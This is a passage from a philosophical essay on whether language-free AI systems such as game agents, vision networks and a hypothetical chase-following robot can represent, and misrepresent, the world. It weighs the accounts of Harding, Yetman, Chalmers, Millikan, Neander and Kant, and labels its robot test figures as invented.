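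Other networks predict the result of an action, which gives their states a further function. Hristov and colleagues tested three of these networks on simulated tasks. They kept the observed outcome the same and gave the network the correct action, no action or the reverse of the correct action. Reversing the action raised the prediction error in all three networks, so their predictions depended on the action. Changing the colours also altered the error, although the simulated objects were in the same positions.

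The clearest evidence of use comes from a system that plays a game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets. The agent had learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without language and without a separate model of how the game works. The researchers proceeded as follows:

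1. They guessed that the agent might keep two facts about each square of the board: from which direction it will next step onto the square, if ever, and in which direction it will next push a box off it.
2. They trained simple probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers that each layer of the agent holds for a square. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board.
3. They put together the answers for all the squares. These usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one game, the agent began with a short route that would not have worked and replaced it with a longer one.
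4. They changed the internal states so that they encoded a different plan, and in this way steered the agent into forming and carrying out plans of their choosing.

The last step shows that the agent uses these states, which the probes alone could not have shown. The revised route also bears on Millikan's point about correction, because the agent seems to have dropped a bad route without trying it. However, the evidence for this is a set of examples, without a count of how often it happens.

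We learn much less about perception from the experiment. The agent receives a description of what is on every square, so nothing about the board is hidden or ambiguous, and the agent doesn't have to interpret an image. Its states concern what it is about to do and how that will affect the boxes. They resemble the hen's food call more than the cat's view of the chase, because they predict the future of the board and also help to bring it about.

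### Why similar states can mislead

Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, by measuring how similar their internal activity is. But a network whose states resembled those of a cat's visual system might still not see what the cat sees. The title of a paper by Theiss, Fausten and Wichmann (2026) gives a reason for caution: *Representation can dissociate from function and behaviour in task-optimised vision networks*.

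The imaginary network with states for distance and colour shows how this can happen. A second network might hold the same two numbers but calculate its pounce from the colour, without using the distance. The two networks would have identical internal states but behave differently. A third network might hold only the distance and pounce exactly as the first does, despite having different internal states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves a related result, that if two networks preserve the same information about the input, they also preserve the same information for any particular task. The reverse doesn't hold, because networks that match on one task may have discarded different information that the task didn't need.

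The measurements can also exaggerate the similarity. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. Larger networks usually hold more numbers in each layer, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated networks. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs, and the best score will be fairly high by luck.

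To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that one network's response to a picture no longer lines up with the other's response to the matching text. They repeat this many times and find the score that shuffled data rarely exceed, usually no more than 5 per cent of the time. They then rescale the real score:

calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

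Any score below the threshold counts as zero. With a real score of 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. Before calibration, a common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose steadily with the size of the model. A measure based on which items are nearest neighbours in each network had a correlation of about 0.85 both before and after. More capable language models were therefore more similar to the vision models in which items were close to each other, but not in how close those items were.

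Networks do agree about neighbours, but that doesn't settle what any of their states represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that similarity between networks doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Two networks might both place the toy rabbit next to real rabbits because both mistake it for a rabbit, or because both have a state for small, furry, fast-moving things and correctly apply it to the toy.

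## Saying what an artificial system would need

Landau and Keren also say that, besides measuring similarity, researchers would have to find the particular states that carry the content, explain how those states contribute to the system's successes and failures, and trace what the states cause inside it. Other philosophers, most of them thinking of language models, have turned demands like these into conditions that experiments can test. Not all of those conditions make sense for a machine that only sees and moves.

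### Conditions for a network's states

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a system into two parts. One part turns an input into a list of numbers, and the other turns the numbers into an output. A task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. On Harding's proposal, the pattern of numbers that the inputs produce represents a property if it meets three conditions:

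1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the numbers for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. The third is meant to explain failures. In one invented example, a language model called BERT wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model processed "waltzes" as a verb. For Harding, a state is incorrect if the later part of the system, processing it in the usual way, treats the input as having a property that the input lacks.

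Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states conditions for any organised physical system, including a fish or a computer. A system's internal state R represents a feature z if:

1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to z.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

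Yetman thinks these conditions are jointly sufficient but doesn't say whether each is necessary. The first uses a standard measure called mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H(R) measures how unpredictable R is, and H(R | z) measures how unpredictable it remains when z is given. This condition is easy to satisfy because any reduction in unpredictability is enough. The measure is also symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. The other conditions therefore have to rule out most of the cases that don't qualify.

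Yetman explains them with a map of Toronto. A traveller who steers by the map exploits what it shows, but someone who mops up milk with it doesn't. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it plays no part in any behaviour related to ink, so it doesn't represent the ink. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it, and it can be robust without being successful. A traveller who always reads the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using it as a map.

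Yetman leaves out Harding's third condition. For a driver who keeps to the highways, a map that gets the highways right and everything else wrong is as good as a perfect one. Accuracy and inaccuracy by themselves therefore don't explain success and failure.

That is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't settle whether a system can be wrong. Suppose that in every scene a network has processed, the animal being chased was also the animal in front. One state could then meet all four of Yetman's conditions for "chased" and also for "in front". If the network is now in that state when a dog trots behind a rabbit without chasing it, the state is wrong if it means "chased" and right if it means "in front". Harding's conditions don't determine which reading is correct either, because the researcher picks the property, but they do require the researcher to specify which outputs would be mistakes.

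Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more permissive. He focuses mainly on propositional attitudes such as belief and desire, but extends the idea to "generalized" attitudes, whose contents need not be structured like sentences and might be spatial structures or sets of possible worlds. A mouse's map-like state of its surroundings would count, as would the state of a bee sensing its environment, and what these states present could be true or false. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, though he acknowledges that the exact conditions for having such attitudes still need to be worked out.

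Chalmers also warns that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell what it represents. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a robot with active states for a dog, a rabbit and chasing might represent either animal as the chaser. Researchers must also find out whether a state describes the world or sets a goal, since "the robot is near the rabbit" could do either.

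### What carries over to systems without language

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means that a model's attitudes to related statements fit together, and uniformity means that it encodes truth in the same way across different subjects. The paper notes that neither has a counterpart in Harding's account of linguistic properties. Yetman likewise thinks they may apply to belief but not to representation in general. A robot that registers only where a rabbit is has no attitudes to statements, so failing these two conditions is no reason to deny that it represents the rabbit's location.

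The information and use requirements in Harding's scheme apply easily to systems without language. Camera pictures can replace sentences, and reward can replace a score for good answers. The tests have to change, though. Researchers can check a language model by altering an internal state and reading its new answers, but with a robot they have to watch where it goes.

The idea of misrepresentation also applies to artificial systems. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three conditions to a small network whose task needs no language. The network receives two pairs of items and classifies the pairs as alike if the items match in both pairs or in neither. If the items are faces, one of the network's internal variables might correspond to whether the two faces in a pair have the same expression. The variable carries this information and the network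 uses it. If the variable takes the value for "same" when the expressions differ, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the faces, and this may explain its wrong answer.

However, the example assumes that the network's inputs already stand for faces. Someone judging a camera-guided robot can't assume that its inputs stand for animals, so the test for distal content has to come first. Systematically assigning meanings to the robot's numbers doesn't help either. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) do this for a broad class of networks in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, but they say that such an interpretation doesn't show that the numbers represent anything.

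### Whether training can replace evolution

A network has no ancestors, so theories that base content on evolved functions seem to exclude it. Landau and Keren reply with Shea's view that functions can also come from learning. The clearest case is reward training, in which a robot tries actions and the changes to its connections that bring more reward tend to persist. If a state helps the robot get reward because the state correlates with chases, training will preserve it for that reason, much as evolution preserved the toad's prey cells because they led to food.

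Harding thinks a trained network's functions are easier to identify than an animal's, because engineers write down the quantity that training is supposed to improve. But she points out that many models go through several stages of training with different objectives. A state might acquire one function in the first stage and another in the next.

Training may also reward something other than what the engineers want. Suppose they want a robot to stay near a rabbit, and they reward it for staying near a radio tag on the rabbit's collar. The tag often falls off, and the robot learns to wait beside it in the grass. The robot's states then have functions concerning the tag rather than the rabbit. This helps the case for representation, because it means the functions depend on what happened in training and not on anyone's intentions.

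The type of training matters too. If a robot is rewarded for reaching an animal, its reward depends on where the animal is. But for the states of a video network such as V-JEPA, one could argue that their only function is to predict encodings, and that keeping track of a ball is a means to this. The case for distal functions is therefore stronger for the robot than for the video network.

Even if training supplies functions, philosophers may disagree about which failures are errors. Harding describes two ways a representation can be incorrect. The part of the system that produces it may malfunction, or that part may work properly in surroundings unlike those in training. She notes that supporters of Neander's kind of theory usually deny that a state misrepresents in the second case. So if a robot trained only on chases mistakes two animals running from a fire for a chase, it might be wrong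 on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

### Whether the content belongs to the machine

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, recalls a "Weather Rock" that hangs from a tree at an Australian club. A sign explains that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if the rock is swinging, it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, but reporting the weather is its function only as a joke. A thermometer really has the function of showing the temperature, because people make it for that purpose. Müller asks whether this function makes the thermometer a representation in its own right or only a representation for its makers.

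Adams and Maher use Haugeland's distinction between content that is derived and content that is not. A secret signal's content is derived because the signal means something only by agreement between two people. A photocopy's image similarly derives from another image. Not all content can be derived, because a series of copies has to start with an original. If the robot's states mean "chased" only because engineers interpret them that way, any error is in the engineers' interpretation.

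This suspicion applies to some robots. In the 1980s and 1990s, Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple reflexes. In one called Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander and the third sent it to explore distant places. Brooks wrote that each sonar echo "represented a repulsive force", but Müller complains that Brooks didn't explain in what sense. Elsewhere Brooks said that, at best, one process passes a number to another. It isn't clear that the number would represent an obstacle if Brooks hadn't described it that way.

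A thermometer's manufacturer chooses how its scale corresponds to temperature, though the labels on the scale can still be wrong. In a trained network, however, nobody decides what each internal number will stand for. Researchers have to discover this, and they can be mistaken. For example, if they label a state "chased" and changing it alters only the robot's speed, the label is wrong.

A critic can answer that people still chose the reward, so the functions are theirs. But people also bred retrievers to fetch birds, and we don't conclude that a retriever sees a bird only in a borrowed sense. The comparison is imperfect, because dogs could see long before anyone bred them, whereas everything the robot does originates in somebody's project. Still, where a function came from is separate from how it operates now. If everyone who built the robot forgot about it, the same state would keep steering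 it towards the same animals, and its mistakes would have the same effects. I think this shows that the content doesn't depend on a reader, though not that the robot has purposes of its own.

A thermometer fails Adams and Maher's own test because it can't respond to its errors. A robot responds to its errors during training, and it also does so after training if it stops following an animal when an apparent chase turns out not to be one.

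### Whether something must be at stake

Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. On this view, a standard of accuracy has authority over a system only if getting things right matters to the system. An animal that misjudges a chase may starve or be eaten, but a robot that follows the wrong animal loses nothing it cares about.

The requirement is too strong if it applies to each perception. The cat on the wall was the hard case because it has nothing to gain or lose from the chase. Adams and Maher also accept that a system can misrepresent things without practical consequences, although they follow Haugeland in much else.

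It is more plausible to require that the creature have something at stake in general, as a cat does because it can go hungry or die. To test this, suppose we change only the robot's battery, so that it recharges only while the robot follows the right animal, and the robot will stop working if it makes too many mistakes. On the next run, the robot confuses the chaser with the chased and follows the wrong animal. Its network is the same as before, and so is the explanation of this failure. It would therefore be odd to say that the robot's state could be inaccurate only after we changed the battery.

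A defender of the requirement may say that a battery isn't a real stake, because the robot doesn't mind stopping. That may be true, but then the requirement is about feeling or caring, and we would need a further argument that only a creature that feels can be wrong about where a rabbit is. The requirement does identify a real difference, since a cat's perception serves the cat, while nothing so far shows that anything is good or bad for the robot.

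### Whether there must be a unified subject

Kant's demand for a unity of consciousness might seem impossible to test on a machine. Richard Evans tried to build part of it into one. In *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Kim and Schönecker (2022), he describes a program called the Apperception Engine. It receives a sequence of sensor readings without labels and has to make sense of them as a world of lasting objects that change according to laws. It does three things together:

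1. It connects the readings by a few basic relations, such as one thing's being inside another or one state's following another.
2. It sorts the raw readings under general concepts.
3. It forms rules that connect the concepts.

The program may connect, sort and form rules in any way that satisfies certain conditions of unity. Every object must belong to a single space, a causal rule must support every change, and a general constraint must support every claim that two states exclude each other. Each concept must also belong to a set of alternatives.

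In Evans's main example, the program receives noisy readings from two light sensors. It sorts the readings into two kinds, *p* and *q*, and finds that *q* moves from each sensor to its neighbour on the right. Two sensors aren't enough to explain the timing, so the program adds a hypothetical third sensor that it can't observe, arranges all three in a ring, and fills in readings for the third.

The program could also have satisfied the conditions by sorting every reading as *p*. Nothing would then change, and the program would need no causal rules. It selects the richer account because that account distinguishes more of the readings, but the alternative shows that a unified view of the world can fail to distinguish between them. We also learn little about distal content from the example, because the objects in the program's theory are the sensors. Evans acknowledges that the program is given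 the sensors as lasting objects, while Kant's perceiver would have to work out that there were any lasting objects.

According to Evans, Kant thought that the conditions for experiencing a single world are also the conditions for there being a self that experiences it. But the Apperception Engine has no self-consciousness, as Evans acknowledges. He distinguishes connecting one's perceptions into a whole, which the program attempts, from being able to think of them as one's own, which it does not attempt. In another chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection, Tobias Schlicht quotes Henry Allison's objection that reading Kant's theory as information processing leaves out the "self-conscious, apperceptive character" of cognition. If Allison is right, the Apperception Engine meets at most part of Kant's demand.

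That doesn't settle whether its states could be accurate. Evans follows Kant in holding that only judgements are true or false, but a state that is neither might still be accurate. The same holds for animals' states on Kant's view.

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker makes a stronger claim about machines. As *Machine Intentions* reconstructs her argument, an original agent must be able to form intentions, which requires an irreducible first-person perspective. Machines necessarily lack that perspective, so they cannot be original agents. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about agency. A robot might have no intentions of its own and still have a state that is wrong about who is chasing whom. The cat might also fail to be an original agent in Baker's sense.

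A weaker kind of unity does seem necessary. If one part of a robot registered a dog, another registered a rabbit and nothing combined the two states, no state of the robot could present one animal as chasing the other. The two states have to contribute to a common view of the scene, and that view has to affect what the robot does. This doesn't require a central self. Müller argues that Brooks's robots are distinctive because they lack a central controller, not because they lack representations. One of them, Toto, built a simple map of the places it had visited and kept track of where it was on the map.

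### A robot that follows chased animals

Suppose engineers build a wheeled robot with a camera and no language. It practises for months in a walled yard with remote-controlled models of animals. It earns one point for each second it stays about three metres from a model that another is chasing. It earns nothing for following the chaser or a model that happens to be running in front of another. The operators know which models they have programmed to chase, but the robot receives only the camera's pictures and the reward. After training, the engineers hold its connections fixed.

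Researchers then test the robot. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A model of twice the usual size runs from a chaser | The robot follows at 3.2 metres. Keeping the image at its usual size would have put it at 6 metres |
| A probe reads from the robot's internal states which model is being chased | Right in 94% of new chases. A similar probe on the raw pictures is right in 57% |
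| A model repeats the movements of a chased model, but nothing is chasing it | The probe picks it rather than its companion in 52% of trials |
| The researchers swap the internal roles of chaser and chased | The robot turns and follows the chaser in 81 of 100 trials |
| They make random internal changes of the same size | It follows the chaser in 6 of 100 trials |
| The chaser gives up and turns away | The robot stops following within five seconds in 72 of 100 trials |
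| The robot meets chases in unfamiliar gardens | It follows the right animal in 88 of 100 trials |

The robot's lack of language and self-consciousness doesn't disqualify it, so the judge can begin with the distal test. If the robot relied on image size, it would stay about 6 metres from the large model, where the model's image is the usual size. It stays close to 3 metres instead, which suggests that it responds to distance. But the robot may be doing something simpler, keeping the animal's feet at the same height in the picture, which on flat ground would also keep it 3 metres away. The researchers should repeat the test on a slope, where the feet of an animal 3 metres away can appear at a different height.

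The probe's score of 94 per cent shows how much information the robot has about the roles. If each model is equally likely to be the chased one, and the probe errs equally often in both directions, then:

information = 1 + 0.94 log₂ 0.94 + 0.06 log₂ 0.06 ≈ 0.67 bits

A probe can extract at most 1 bit of information, and one that did no better than chance would extract none. The probe scored 52 per cent on the model that nothing is chasing, which is close to chance, so it isn't just detecting a style of running.

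The swaps show that the robot uses this information. They redirect it 75 percentage points more often than the random changes do, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 84 points from 100 trials of each kind. When redirected, the robot follows the chaser at the usual distance, as it would if the chaser were being chased. If the swaps had made it stop or drive in circles, the researchers might only have damaged it.

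The 12 failures in unfamiliar gardens are the most useful evidence of error. Suppose the probe finds the roles reversed in 9 of them. Suppose also that when the researchers repeat those chases and correct the roles inside the network, the robot follows the right animal in 8. The network's reversal of the roles would then explain why the robot went to the chaser rather than to a tree or a wall. The same reasoning supports calling the cat's distance estimate wrong when its pounce lands short.

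A real dog and a real rabbit run across the lawn to escape a grass fire. The dog is behind the rabbit and turns when the rabbit turns. The probe's output classifies the rabbit as chased, and the robot follows the rabbit. In my view the robot's state is inaccurate. It picks out both animals and is roughly right about where they are, but it is wrong about the relation between them. In training, the robot was rewarded for following the animal in front only when another animal was chasing it, so "chased" explains the state's success better than "in front" does.

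The content of the robot's perception is still modest. The tests don't show that the robot represents the rabbit as a rabbit, since it treats models and animals alike. To find out whether it represents fleeing as well as being chased, researchers would need to test it with two kinds of sheep, as in the experiment proposed for the cat.

Other standards give different verdicts on the robot, and different evidence would overturn them.

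| Standard | Verdict | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Burge's constancy | Probably passes for distance | On a slope, the robot keeps the animal's feet at the same height in the picture |
| Harding | Represents which animal is being chased, and can misrepresent it | Swapping the roles redirects the robot no more often than random changes do |
| Yetman | Represents which animal is being chased | The robot succeeds only in scenes that it has already met |
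| Chalmers | Has a generalized attitude, either descriptive or a goal | The state turns out neither to describe anything nor to set a goal |
| Millikan | Wrong about the fire | Training records show that following any animal in front earned reward |
| Neander | Possibly right about the fire, if the content is a pattern of movement | The state follows real chases even when their patterns of movement differ |
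| Adams and Maher | Can respond to some errors | The robot gives up after a fixed time, whatever the chaser does |
| Something at stake | Fails | The robot turns out to have needs or feelings of its own |
| Kant's self-conscious subject | Fails | The robot can think of its states as its own |

Yetman's test of unfamiliar scenes is especially important because a large enough network might store a huge list of pictures and matching movements. Yetman describes a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. When researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, so it can't have relied only on games it had stored. The robot's 88 successes in 100 are similar evidence if the new gardens really differ from the yard.

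Applying Chalmers's distinction requires a further experiment, because the state may describe the scene ("that one is being chased"), set a goal ("follow that one") or do both. Researchers could retrain only the last part of the network, rewarding the robot for keeping away from chased animals. If the same state then steers the robot away from them, the state describes the scene and the rest of the network supplies the goal. If the robot has to develop a new state, the old one was probably closer to an instruction.

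The disagreement between Millikan and Neander is harder to settle, but researchers can repeat the robot's history, which they can't do with the cat's. They could train one copy with the original reward for following chased animals and another with a reward for following any animal in front. If only the first copy learned to ignore animals that merely happened to be in front, the original reward would have produced the state's sensitivity to chasing. That would strengthen the claim that the fire caused an error, although a follower of Neander could still say the state represents a particular pattern of movement.

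### Consciousness and moral status

None of these results shows that the robot is conscious, since it could pass every test in the table without experiencing anything. Yetman says that representations need not be conscious or open to introspection, and that the standard examples are unconscious states such as cognitive maps and feature detectors. Harding's conditions concern parts of a system, not what a whole person thinks or experiences.

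Chalmers introduces generalized attitudes partly so that researchers can study an AI system's models and goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. He notes that Eric Schwitzgebel proposed a modified notion, "belief*", in 2023 to avoid questions about consciousness. If a generalized attitude were enough for consciousness, Chalmers's thermostat would be conscious, and very few people would accept that without a separate argument.

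Moral status requires a further step. On one common view, a being matters morally for its own sake only if it can feel pleasure or suffer. The robot's reward, which may look like pleasure, was a number that the engineers used during training to adjust the network's connections and no longer calculate. On another view, having interests or goals of one's own may be enough, even without feelings. The robot has a better claim to moral status on this view, but its steering towards chased animals doesn't show that it is better off when it reaches them.

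A theory on which certain kinds of representation are conscious would connect representation with consciousness. The robot would then need representations of those kinds, and being right or wrong about a chase wouldn't be enough to show that it had them. Failing the tests wouldn't show that the robot wasn't conscious, either. If Burge is right that pains are not in themselves accurate or inaccurate, a creature could suffer even if none of its states represented anything.
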